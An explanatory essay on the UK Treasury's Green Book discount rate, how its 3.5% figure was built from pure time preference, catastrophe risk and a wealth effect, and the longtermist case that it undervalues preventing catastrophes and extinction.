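# The UK Treasury's Green Book discount rate and the longtermist case against it

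## What is the Green Book, and how did it arrive at 3.5%?

The Green Book is the UK Treasury's guidance on appraisal, which means comparing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways government might achieve an objective. UK departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow it when proposing significant public spending, and officials also use it to appraise new regulations. According to the Treasury's web page for the guidance, *The Green Book* (2013), the devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it too, and charities may have to follow it when bidding for central government money. The guidance covers how to advise decision makers, but it does not set the government's objectives or determine ministers' decisions.

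Much of that advice depends on one number, the discount rate, which sets how much a future cost or benefit counts today. The Treasury's headline rate was 3.5% a year from 2003 until October 2026, when it fell to 3%. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, have made most of their arguments against the older rate.

### Discounting and present value

At 3.5%, the Treasury treats £103.50 next year as worth the same as £100 today, after adjusting for inflation. Each year of delay divides a benefit's value by 1.035, so a benefit *t* years away keeps 1/1.035^*t* of its value. This fraction is called the discount factor, and multiplying the benefit by it gives the present value.

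Suppose a flood barrier costs £1 million today and its only effect is to prevent £3 million of damage 30 years from now. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the February guidance that set out the old rate for the last time, gives a discount factor of 0.3563 for year 30, so the benefit has a present value of about £1.07 million, slightly more than the barrier costs. If the flood comes in year 50 instead, the factor is 0.1973 and the present value falls to £0.59 million, less than the barrier costs. The barrier breaks even if the flood comes between years 32 and 33.

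### Four numbers in one rate

The formal name of the rate is the social time preference rate, or STPR. Until October 2026 the Treasury calculated it like this:

STPR = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

The first term, δ (delta), is pure time preference, which gives wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. *A formula for success* (2020), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, shows that a δ of 0.5% makes the welfare of people alive in 139 years count half as much as that of people alive today. Many economists and philosophers would set δ at zero on moral grounds.

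L is an allowance for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals do not normally include. If something may wipe out a benefit before anyone enjoys it, the benefit is worth less now.

The last part, μg, is the wealth effect. Here g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ (mu), the elasticity of marginal utility of consumption, measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. With μ at 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another pound to them. At 2% growth, average consumption doubles in about 35 years, so the wealth effect alone halves the weight given to a pound that reaches the average person 35 years from now. That pound counts for less because the Treasury expects the person to be twice as rich, not because this part of the formula gives their wellbeing less weight.

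The wealth effect accounts for 2 points of the 3.5%, and would remain if the Treasury set both δ (impatience) and L (the chance of disaster) to zero. People often assume that δ and L make up the whole rate, but together they add only 1.5 points. The Treasury's terminology makes this mistake easier, because it groups δ and L as "time preference" and then calls the entire rate the social time preference rate. Rejecting pure time preference would lower the rate by only half a point, and a critic who wants a rate much below 2% also has to dispute the wealth effect.

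The formula dates from 2003. Before that, the Treasury based the rate mainly on opportunity cost, the return that money would have earned in the private sector. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the technical volume of the review that preceded the cut to 3%, trace the rate from 8% for nationalised industries in 1967 to 10% in 1969. For public services it then went to 7% in 1980, 5% in 1982 and 6% by the end of that decade. The 7% included two points to offset officials' habit of overestimating benefits and underestimating costs, and the 6% included a similar allowance. The ministerial statement of January 2003 (Hansard 2003) said that the new edition "unbundles" the old rate, with 3.5% for time preference and a separate, explicit correction for optimism. The fall from 6% to 3.5% was therefore only partly a decision to give future effects more weight, since the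 correction for optimism had moved to another part of the appraisal.

A short annex to the 2003 edition of *The Green Book* gives the evidence. The Treasury cited estimates of μ both above and below 1. It based g on UK growth per head of 2.1% a year between 1950 and 1998, which it rounded down. For δ it relied on the economist M. F. G. Scott, who had estimated 0.5%, while other estimates ranged from zero to 0.5%. The Treasury rejected zero because it thought it implausible that people have no pure time preference, but this doesn't settle whether a government should have one.

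### Where the 1% for catastrophe came from

The 2003 *Green Book* defined L broadly, as the chance of a disaster that would eliminate the benefits of every public project, or at least change them drastically and unpredictably. The Treasury's examples were natural disasters, major wars, and technological advances that make a project obsolete early. The Treasury admitted that the risk was hard to quantify and gave four estimates in a footnote: 1.0% from Newbery (1992), 1.2% from Kula (1987), 1.2% from Pearce and Ulph (1995), and 1.1%, falling to 1% in the near future, from Oxera's *A Social Time Preference Rate for Use in Long-Term Discounting* (2002), a report for three government departments.

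The four estimates do not all measure the same thing, so their closeness is weaker corroboration than it appears. Freeman and Groom checked the sources and found that three of the four rest on personal mortality. Kula, for instance, argued that people discount their own futures by the chance that they will not be alive to enjoy them, and so used the average annual death rate, estimated at 1.18% for 1975. Only Newbery's figure concerns catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and it reflects a perceived risk that mankind will end within 100 years. The mortality figures have little bearing on the definition they are meant to support, because a bridge keeps carrying traffic when one person in a hundred dies each year and others are born.

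If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1%, the probability of 30 years passing without one would be about 75%, according to *Social Discount Rates for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a 2018 report for the Treasury by Freeman, Groom and Spackman. The same formula gives 37% over a century. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1%, which implies about 90% over a century, but Stern was counting only the end of human society. A 1% yearly risk would be extremely pessimistic for human extinction, but less so for war, obsolescence or disaster ruining a typical public project, though none of the four sources estimated that risk.

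Freeman and colleagues call L "a practical short-cut". They say it covers three things: the risk of a national catastrophe that ends the current social structure, appraisers' general tendency to miss risks, and a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. Their example of a missed risk is a Japanese tsunami that led Germany to shut nuclear power stations early. Using the Treasury's parameters, they estimate the income premium at 0.075% for an average project, so nearly all of L's 1% has to come from the other two.

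HM Treasury kept changing the wording but not the number. By the 2018 edition, it had dropped major wars from the examples and added the income premium, under the name "systemic risk". The February 2026 guidance no longer listed technological obsolescence either, which left natural disasters with no direct connection to the appraisal as the only example, alongside the premium. HM Treasury still gave 1.0%, now as "the probability of catastrophic risk". Because the figure stayed at 1% while the list of events shrank, it is hard to read as an estimate of the chance of those events.

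### Beyond 30 years

The 3.5% rate applied only to the first 30 years, and the Treasury used lower rates after that. These are shown here with two variants. One is a reduced rate that leaves out δ, used for a second calculation on long-lived proposals. The other is a lower rate for effects on health and life.

| Years | Standard rate | Present value of £100 at the end of the period | Rate without δ | Present value of £100 at the end of the period | Health rate |
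|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | £35.63 | 3.00% | £41.20 | 1.500% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | £9.42 | 2.57% | £13.14 | 1.286% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | £2.74 | 2.14% | £4.55 | 1.071% |

Each rate applies only to the years in its own band. The Green Book discounts a benefit in year 50 at 3.5% for the first 30 years and 3% for the next 20.

The discount rate declines over longer horizons because its true value is uncertain. Freeman and Groom give an example in which the true rate is either 1% or 3%, with equal chances. A payment of £100 due in a century is worth about £37 today at 1% and about £5 at 3%. The average is £21, and the constant rate that reduces £100 to £21 over a century is 1.57%, well below the midpoint of 2%. At longer horizons, the 3% case adds less to the average, so the effective rate falls towards 1%. The rate declines this way only if the uncertainty persists. If the rate were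 instead drawn independently each year, high and low years would largely cancel out and the schedule would stay roughly flat.

The UK was the first country to put a declining schedule into its official guidance. On Oxera's advice, the Treasury took the schedule's shape from Newell and Pizer's model of US interest rates between 1798 and 1999. Freeman and Groom call this "somewhat incongruous", since the initial 3.5% rate comes from reasoning about welfare in Britain, not from bond markets.

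The original schedule continued down through 2% and 1.5% to 1% for every year after 300. In 2018 the Treasury stopped the calculation at 125 years and told officials to consider transfers of wealth between generations more broadly beyond that point. The limit barely reduces the value of a steady stream of benefits. Under the old schedule, £1 a year for ever had a present value of about £31, of which only about £1.50 came from the years after 125. But a benefit that arrives wholly after year 125 is no longer counted in the calculation. The February 2026 guidance does not apply the limit to both of its schedules. The standard one stops at year 125, while the one without δ continues past year 300.

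The 1.5% health rate also came in with the 2018 edition. The Treasury reasoned that an extra year of life does not lose its value as incomes rise, so the wealth effect does not apply and only δ + L remains. If the flood barrier's £3 million benefit in year 50 came from saving lives rather than property, its present value would be £1.49 million, and the barrier would comfortably pass the cost-benefit test.

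### The second calculation after the Stern Review

Stern had concluded that applying pure time preference was ethically indefensible where a policy involves large and practically irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present, but the Treasury's standard method included it. The Treasury's response, *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting* (Lowe, 2008), kept the standard rate and added a second calculation with pure time preference (δ) set to zero. Officials had to report and explain both results in the business case, treating the difference as an estimate of the transfer due to pure time preference. At first, this applied only to proposals that ran beyond 50 years and involved very substantial, irreversible transfers between generations. By February 2026, it applied to any proposal that ran beyond 50 years.

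Lowe followed Stern on δ but not on L. He argued that the Treasury's 1% for L covers not only extinction but also unforeseen changes in political priorities, the economy and technology, which matter to an ordinary public project but were largely irrelevant to a global assessment of climate change. The reduced rate therefore starts at 3%. It would have started at 2.1% with Stern's 0.1% for L and the same wealth effect.

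The second calculation raises the present value of £100 in year 100 from £5.08 to £7.74. The increase of about 50% is enough to justify some proposals that would otherwise fail, but the present value is still less than a tenth of the £100.

### Why 3.5% survived the 2018 review

The Treasury's next full review of the rate came out of two workshops, in 2013 and 2016, which Freeman and colleagues wrote up in their 2018 report. By then, new UK estimates put μ nearer 1.5, which would have raised the rate to 4.5%. Setting δ and L to roughly zero, following Stern, would have lowered it to 2%. If growth were 1%, those two rates would fall to 3% and 1%. Growth was the hardest term to predict, because UK consumption per person had risen by 2.2% a year between 1949 and 2016, but by only about 0.2% a year after 2007.

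Freeman and colleagues defended 3.5% as a reasonable consensus position within a range from 1% to 4.5%. One piece of evidence was a survey of nearly 200 economists, whose answers on the separate parameters implied an average rate of 3.48%. The survey supports 3.5% less strongly than that average suggests, because the median implied rate was 3% and the median answer was 2% when economists were asked for a discount rate directly, although the questions concerned projects lasting a century or more. Freeman and colleagues acknowledged that any final number also reflects the political and administrative views of its time.

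Two years later Oxera used another set of defensible values and arrived at 2.45%. The wealth effect rose slightly, to 2.25%, because a higher μ outweighed slower growth. The entire reduction came from setting δ to zero and lowering L to 0.2%.

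## Why do longtermists object to the way the rate is built?

Longtermists accept discounting money, because someone who receives a pound today can invest it and a pound matters less to people who are already rich. They object to applying the same kind of yearly rate to people's lives, and above all to whether there will be any people. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the parts of the rate in an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. He sets pure time preference at zero. He also argues that the wealth effect is irrelevant to whether humanity has a future, because a future, unlike money, does not matter less to the rich. He keeps an allowance for catastrophe, but it can change over time and policy can lower it.

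### Less weight for being born later

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician whose 1928 paper on saving underlies the Treasury's formula, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. The economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity". Arrow (1995) quotes both men in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* before disagreeing with them.

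Longtermists base their case on impartiality. Greaves (2017) argues in *Discounting for Public Policy* that curing someone's headache does the same good whichever year it happens in. She also imagines a woman, Sarah, who could live either in this century or the next. If Sarah's life would go slightly better in the next century and nobody else would be affected, a positive δ can still rank the later life as the worse outcome.

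Anyone who adopts a positive δ also has to decide whether to apply it to the past. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit imagined a person learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At 0.5% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time outweighs more than 25,000 deaths today. An official could avoid this by discounting only forwards from the present, but would then knowingly make choices that will later look wrong, even if nothing unexpected happens. Greaves concedes that this inconsistency is fairly mild, because the official will have regrets but nobody will try to reverse the plan halfway.

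The main ethical defence of a positive δ appeals to partiality. Most people think they may put friends and family ahead of strangers, and perhaps a generation may favour itself in the same way. Mogensen develops this defence in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, while acknowledging that moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero. He also discusses Parfit's objection that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. A mother may buy a present for her own child and not for a stranger's, but she may not drive more carelessly past the stranger's house. If Parfit is right, partiality might support a positive δ for roads and museums but would do little to support one for disasters that kill people.

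### Would a zero rate require extreme saving?

Arrow thought that the economist Tjalling Koopmans gave "a crushing answer" to the impartial view. Suppose only the present generation can make a certain investment, which pays every later generation a small return for ever. Without pure time preference, however much the present generation gives up, short of everything, it should give up more, because one generation loses and an endless series of generations gains. Koopmans (1965), in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, reported the more general result that no utility function over all endless consumption paths can treat every date alike and also meet other reasonable conditions. Koopmans, who still preferred neutrality between generations, wrote that an open-ended future seemed to place "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

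This result gives almost no support to a figure like 0.5%. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that any positive rate, however small, removes the mathematical difficulty, and Greaves offers 10<sup>−100</sup>% a year as an example. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) use no pure time preference. They treat the population as finite because humanity will end at some unknown date, and they weight each generation by the chance that it will exist. This weighting is a discount for extinction, which belongs in L.

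Arrow's other argument is harder to dismiss because he drops the one-off investment and lets every generation save at the same return. With no pure time preference and no technical progress, the best share of income to save is 1/μ. Arrow took 1.5 as a high estimate of μ, which gives a saving rate of two-thirds, and he called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He very tentatively settled on pure time preference of about 1%. Adding the wealth effect gave a total rate between just under 3% and about 4%, depending on growth.

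But a modest δ does not solve the problem in Arrow's own model. If capital earns a yearly return *r*, the best share of income to save is:

saving share = (*r* − δ) / (μ × *r*)

With a return of 5% and μ at 1.5, the Treasury's δ of 0.5% lowers the share from 67% to 60%, and Arrow's 1% lowers it to 53%. But the Treasury sets μ at 1, which raises the share to 90%. Even if all of L counts as a reason to save less, the share is still 70%. Anyone who rejects a zero δ because of its implications for saving should therefore reject the Treasury's parameters too.

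Other economists take the extreme saving rates as a sign that something else in the model is wrong. Some argue for a higher μ, and others for assuming more technical progress, which makes later generations richer without any sacrifice now. With δ at zero, a μ of 3 would cut the saving share to a third. It would also raise the wealth effect to 6% at 2% growth, so a longtermist who answers Arrow this way gets a higher discount rate for ordinary spending, though not for lives.

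Greaves observes that the objection to demanding too much sacrifice is stronger here than in the familiar case of giving to the poor, because the people who benefit from heavy saving will already be richer than those who save. This supports the Treasury's case when the benefit is a faster railway in 2080, but not when it is preventing a collapse that would leave people in 2080 destitute.

### Should the government follow its citizens' preferences?

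William Nordhaus, a climate economist, objected to low rates for a different reason. He argued that economists can observe the return on capital, and cited figures clustered around 6%, far above the Stern Review's discount rate of 1.4%. Even if the market return were only 4%, Stern's values for μ and growth would imply a pure time preference rate of 2.7%, compared with Stern's 0.1%. Nordhaus accused Stern of "Government House utilitarianism", meaning that an elite was imposing its own ethics on everybody else.

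The Treasury's 2003 case for a positive δ appealed partly to people's actual preferences, although the Treasury does not take its rate from markets. Greaves gives several reasons to doubt that a government should copy those preferences. Evidence that people discount their own later years is a poor guide to how a government should treat other people's lives. Ramsey himself may illustrate the difference, because he told a private club at Cambridge that he applied perspective to time as well as space. Arrow took the talk to show that Ramsey, "in a less moral mode", accepted pure time preference. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) gives the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's alternative explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate to the club and a public one in the paper.

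Economists also disagree about what a democratic government is for. Stephen Marglin considered it axiomatic that such a government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Arthur Pigou, writing in 1932, called the state a trustee for unborn generations as well. Future people cannot vote, and today's votes or savings cannot settle whether their interests should count. An economist who recommends a low rate is not overriding an election, since ministers can reject the argument.

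These replies don't refute all of Nordhaus's case. If money spent on a flood barrier would otherwise go into an investment with a higher return, future people may be better off with the investment. That is a reason to choose whichever project helps future people more, but not to spend the money on consumption now or to count anyone's wellbeing for less.

So the ethical case for δ looks weak, at least for serious harms. In February 2026, HM Treasury gave 0% to 1% as the plausible range and used the midpoint. That is a reasonable compromise between economists who disagree, but it does not answer the objection.

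### Policies that change the risk of catastrophe

Longtermists object to applying L to projects that are meant to reduce the risk it represents. A team appraising a bypass can't change the chance of a national disaster, so it makes sense to discount the bypass's later benefits to allow for one. A programme to prevent engineered pandemics, however, is meant to change that chance. If officials apply the same 1% to both, they reduce the programme's benefits in year 30 by about a quarter to allow for disasters, possibly including the one the programme would prevent.

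The Treasury has a good reply, which is that an appraiser can leave the discount rate alone and count the lower risk as a benefit, by multiplying the fall in probability by the deaths and damage the disaster would cause. Officials already value flood defences this way, and the method is easier to check than an adjustment to the rate. They would still need to avoid counting the same disaster again in L.

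What this leaves out depends on how bad the disaster is. A survivable disaster would damage the country's other investments, so lowering the risk makes all of them worth more. Suppose a policy permanently cut L from 1% to 0.9%. With a discount rate that is constant over time, the present value of a hospital that delivers equal benefits for 60 years would rise by about 2%. Every comparable public asset would gain similarly, but an appraisal of pandemic prevention that counts only deaths and immediate damage would leave out these gains.

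An appraiser who counts only the people killed in an extinction leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards, and so misses most of what longtermists care about. Greaves explains that the usual discounting framework takes the size of the population as given, so it provides no way to compare a future that contains people with one that doesn't. Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that preventing an existential catastrophe, even one in the next few years, has an expected value proportional to humanity's whole potential.

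Choosing a discount rate cannot settle whether to count people who will otherwise never exist, which is a question in population ethics. Someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly for those who die can accept a δ of zero and still value preventing it far less than Ord does.

Treating the risk as something policy can change also means that each reduction makes the next one more valuable, because there is more future left to protect. If the yearly chance of extinction stays constant at *h*, humanity can expect to last about 1/*h* years. Cutting the chance from 1% to 0.5% adds about 100 years. Cutting it from 0.2% to 0.1% adds about 500, although the reduction is only a fifth as large.

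### When successors are poorer, or dead

The wealth effect is the largest part of the old rate, and it depends on a forecast that consumption per person will grow at 2% a year. Arrow regarded the effect as fairly uncontroversial, and for most projects it is the easiest part of the rate to defend. But disaster prevention brings its benefits when that forecast has turned out to be wrong.

The standard rate gives £100 of benefit in year 30 a present value of £36, because by then the average person should be about 80% richer. If a catastrophe has instead halved consumption from today's level, an extra pound is worth twice as much to people as it is now, and the wealth effect turns negative. With δ and L unchanged, the yearly rate becomes about −0.8% and the £100 has a present value of £128. A stockpile of food or medicine that people will use only after such a collapse is therefore worth more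 than three times its value at the standard rate.

Raising μ makes the difference larger. With μ at 1.5, the benefit falls to £27 if growth continues and rises to £181 if consumption halves. Greaves notes more generally that μ measures aversion to risk and inequality as well as how far people should favour the present over a richer future. A high μ, which economists often cite as a reason to do less for the future, is also a reason to do more for anyone who might be left poor.

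The Treasury can fairly reply that very few projects work like this. If the chance of the collapse is 1 in 100, allowing for it raises the expected value of a pound in year 30 by less than 3%, so a road appraisal can ignore it. This supports keeping the standard rate for roads and using a different one for projects that pay off mainly in bad times. Freeman and Groom later recommended a lower rate for what they called "social insurance" projects.

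Extinction needs separate treatment because the loss is one of wellbeing, and a pound has no value to people who are dead or were never born. The Treasury already removes the wealth effect when it values health and life, so its 1.5% health rate is consistent with Ord's view on this point. The objection applies when officials value a catastrophe as lost output and then discount the total at 3.5%, as if a richer population would still be there to absorb the loss.

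### What does 1% a year imply?

An L of 1%, taken literally, implies a 63% chance that Britain will be devastated within a century, though L was never purely a forecast of disaster. Stern's 0.1% implies about a 10% chance of extinction in that time from causes other than climate change. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, or about 0.18% a year if the risk is constant.

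Ord's estimate is alarming by most standards, but L is more than five times as high. Replacing L with Ord's figure would have lowered the old headline rate to about 2.7%. The two numbers measure different risks, however. Ord's covers extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation but leaves out disasters from which humanity would recover, so a war that ruined Britain for thirty years would count towards L but not towards Ord's one in six.

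The choice matters most when the whole future is at risk. Suppose a programme removes a one-off 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity dies out this year. Assume that wellbeing, population and living standards would otherwise stay at today's levels, that people not yet born count in full, and that the programme does not affect later risks. If the rate is constant and there is no final year, the future is worth 1 divided by the rate, in years of present wellbeing, and the programme is worth a thousandth of that.

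| Yearly rate | What the rate includes | Value of the future, in years of present wellbeing | Value of removing a 1 in 1,000 extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | The full old headline rate | 29 | 10 days |
| 1.5% | δ and L | 67 | 24 days |
| 1.0% | L only | 100 | 37 days |
| 0.18% | Ord's risk estimate only | 550 | 200 days |
| 0.1% | Stern's risk estimate only | 1,000 | 1 year |

Longtermists find the top row the most shocking, but it is also the least fair to the Treasury, because it applies the wealth effect directly to wellbeing, which the formula was never meant to do. If the flow were consumption growing at 2% a year, discounting it at 3.5% would give about 68 years, almost the same as the 1.5% row. The better comparison is therefore between 67 and 1,000 years, a factor of 15 rather than 35.

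Most of that gap comes from L. Setting δ to zero while leaving L at 1% only raises the value from 67 years to 100. But δ has a large effect when L is small: adding the Treasury's δ of 0.5% to Stern's L of 0.1% cuts the value from 1,000 years to 167. This is why Ord says in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that evaluations of permanent changes to humanity's future are usually extremely sensitive to pure time preference. The Green Book's 125-year limit also matters more at low rates. It removes less than half a year of value at 3.5%, but at 0.1% it cuts the value from 1,000 years to 117.

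The table's assumption of constant risk may also be wrong. If Ord's 0.18% lasted for a century and the yearly risk then fell to 0.01%, the future would be worth about 8,400 years of present wellbeing instead of 550. Philosophers disagree about whether there is good reason to expect such a fall, and much of the case for an enormous future depends on it. With δ at 0.5%, the 8,400 years would drop to about 170.

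## What have UK existential-risk policy writers asked for, and would a lower rate deliver it?

UK writers on existential risk want the Treasury to lower its discount rate, but most of their proposals are for new institutions and more money. The most detailed request about the rate comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. Its report *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) makes 19 recommendations to the government on biosecurity, artificial intelligence, risk management and research. One of them, about a page long, concerns the Green Book.

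On that page, Ord and colleagues ask the Treasury to lower the rate, make it fall faster in the long run and set pure time preference (δ) to zero. They also want the Treasury to acknowledge that its formula does not work for major disasters, which could shrink the economy, and to say more about how to count second-order effects. They do not propose a figure for the new rate. Their reasons are fairness to children and grandchildren, and the incentives of officials who face short-term pressures. They do not discuss the catastrophe-risk term (L) there, or the value of the people who might live if humanity survives.

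Setting δ to zero would have been a modest change. It would have lowered the headline rate only to 3%, which officials already used in the second calculation for very long-lived proposals. The request about disasters could matter more, because people are poorer after a collapse, and allowing for that can more than triple the value of a stockpile meant for use then.

Most of the other recommendations don't depend on the discount rate. They include a government Chief Risk Officer, a team to run disaster exercises, screening of synthetic DNA orders for dangerous pathogens, and free computing power for AI safety research. The yearly costs Ord and colleagues give total about £53 million, including £35 million for computing. They put the cost of Covid-19 to the UK at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. A £53 million package would therefore pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another such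 loss by about 1 in 5,600. The government would pay each year for that year's protection, so this break-even figure is almost the same at any discount rate.

### New institutions and a spending target

Other UK proposals contain less about discounting, or nothing. *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018) does not mention it. The paper compares bodies that six governments or parliaments have set up to look after the long term, and concludes that politicians tend to get rid of the powerful ones. Israel's commission could in effect veto bills, and lapsed after one five-year term. Hungary's commissioner took on more than 200 substantive cases a year, and lost most of the office's powers within about four years. Finland's Committee for the Future, which has little formal power, has lasted since 1993.

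Jones and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small steps: a cross-party parliamentary group, an expert advisory panel and a duty to describe the long-term risks of each government bill. A formal committee of both Houses would follow later. Parliamentarians registered the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) provided its secretariat.

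The idea that discounting discourages spending on risk reached Parliament in 2021, through a Lords committee on risk planning. Two of its members, Martin Rees and Des Browne, had endorsed *Future Proof*, and Rees had co-founded CSER. Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to the committee mentioned amending the Green Book as one way to encourage officials to prioritise the long term. The committee cites CSER's evidence on another subject, the use of horizon scanning and scenarios in risk planning.

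The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) states that the Green Book's discount rates favour short-term gains and discourage spending on risk. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that discounting was "not suited to insurance risk of the kind we are talking about". Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, called for a change in the government's accounting methods. The committee asked for a spending target for resilience, based on what an independent preparedness office judged necessary, but did not recommend a different discount rate.

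Research cited by the committee gives some reason to doubt that the rate was the main problem. It finds that the benefits of reducing disaster risk average about four times the costs. Even if that figure ignored discounting, a project with that return would pass at the Treasury's old rates as long as its benefits arrived within about 41 years. Most spending on flood defences or medical stockpiles should start to produce benefits well before then.

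The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepts "the principle of investing in resilience" and promises to explore it in a forthcoming strategy. It neither accepts nor rejects the spending target and does not mention the Green Book or discounting. The government also postponed a decision on the preparedness office and a Chief Risk Officer.

### Prevention can pass at 7%

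Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), find that catastrophe prevention is good value for the United States even at a high discount rate, which suggests that discounting is not the main obstacle. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and most of the benefits they count go to people who are already alive.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, more than half the world's population. An average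 American's chance of dying in one within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then list measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. From there the calculation is short:

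- A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, the present value is $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans alive today, which leaves $517 billion for them alone.

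The package passes even on the last figure. The full benefit would fall below $400 billion only if the discount rate exceeded 12%. If only people alive today counted, that threshold would be almost 10%. At the 10% rate that the Treasury set in 1969, the full benefit would be about $490 billion.

The weakest step is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That may well be right, but they have no record of similar catastrophes to check it against. At a 7% discount rate, the package needs a cut of 0.062 points to break even, so it would not break even if the true effect were half of what they assume. Removing the 7% discount rate would roughly double the value of a benefit ten years away, as would doubling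 the estimated effect on risk. Their best guess of that effect is five times their cautious estimate.

Their argument for the pandemic measures is better grounded because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, and one estimate puts Covid-19's cost to the US at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the measures to cost. However, the past rate is only a rough guide to future risk.

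The result does not carry over directly to Britain, which has about a fifth as many people as the United States. If the UK paid for the whole package and counted only British lives, it would save about 38,000 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, these would be worth $268 billion, so the package would fail a cost-benefit test even without discounting. Shulman and Thornley point out that countries could share the cost. The UK could also choose cheaper measures, as Ord and colleagues propose. But when most of the benefits go to people in other countries, the appraisal depends more on whether it counts those people and who else pays than on the discount rate.

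Some longtermists would object that this approach concedes too much. Shulman and Thornley reject a policy based on the loss of all future generations because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept it. A longtermist can fairly reply that many moral views treat human extinction as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice. But a finance ministry can't work out how much to spend from that reply, whereas cost-benefit analysis gives it a limit.

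Shulman and Thornley also think that going beyond that limit would add little safety. The best measures against existential risk would already have funding, and each further measure would have less risk to remove. In their illustration, safer research and a pathogen-monitoring network would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. Whichever came first would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other would remove only 0.25. Such diminishing returns seem plausible for measures against the same threat, but less so for a threat that the cheaper measures do not address.

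### When the benefits come late

Suppose the UK could spend £1 billion now to cut the yearly chance of a £500 billion disaster from 1% to 0.9%, an expected saving of £0.5 billion a year. The table shows what this saving is worth if the protection lasts from year 1 to year 30, and if it lasts from year 76 to year 125. Repairing a waste store that would otherwise start leaking in 75 years might bring the later benefits.

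| Discounting | Benefits in years 1–30 | Benefits in years 76–125 |
|---|---|---|
| Old standard schedule, starting at 3.5% | £9.2 billion | £1.3 billion |
| Old schedule without δ, starting at 3% | £9.8 billion | £2.0 billion |
| Old health schedule, starting at 1.5% | £12.0 billion | £6.9 billion |
| No discounting | £15.0 billion | £25.0 billion |

The early programme passes easily in every row. At 3.5% it would still break even if it cut the yearly risk by 0.011 points, about a ninth of the assumed 0.1. An official who rejected it would need a reason other than the discount rate. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives a similar example in *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*. A policy that costs £100 a year for five years and returns £100 a year for 15 years has much the same benefit-cost ratio at all three discount rates it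 tests.

Discounting matters far more for the late programme. It removes about 95% of the benefit on the old standard schedule, and the programme only just passes. If the programme cost £1.5 billion, it would fail on that schedule but pass without δ. Ord and colleagues would gain most here from a lower rate that falls faster over time.

Even here, the assumed growth in damage can matter as much as the discount rate. The example holds the damage at £500 billion, but a richer country has more to lose. If the damage grew with the economy at 2% a year, the late programme would be worth £9.2 billion on the old standard schedule instead of £1.3 billion. An appraiser who assumes economic growth when setting the discount rate should also consider whether that growth would increase the damage.

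### What a lower rate would leave unchanged

Before officials can discount the damage from a disaster, they have to estimate it. The UK's 2017 National Risk Register said an emerging infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths. On that estimate, preparing for something like Covid-19 would have looked like poor value at any discount rate. Ord and colleagues call this a very large underestimate and say the government's main risk assessment tends to leave out future and low-probability risks.

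Better methods will help only so far. The Cabinet Office agreed to assess some risks up to five years ahead, but said that for malicious threats the uncertainty becomes "unacceptably high" after two years. Discounting at 3.5% removes less than 7% of a benefit two years away. Experts also disagree widely about yearly risks. One estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite, for a US–Russian nuclear war arising from a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, runs from 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The benefit of prevention is 25 times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom, whereas removing all discounting from the early programme in the example above raises its value by less than two-thirds.

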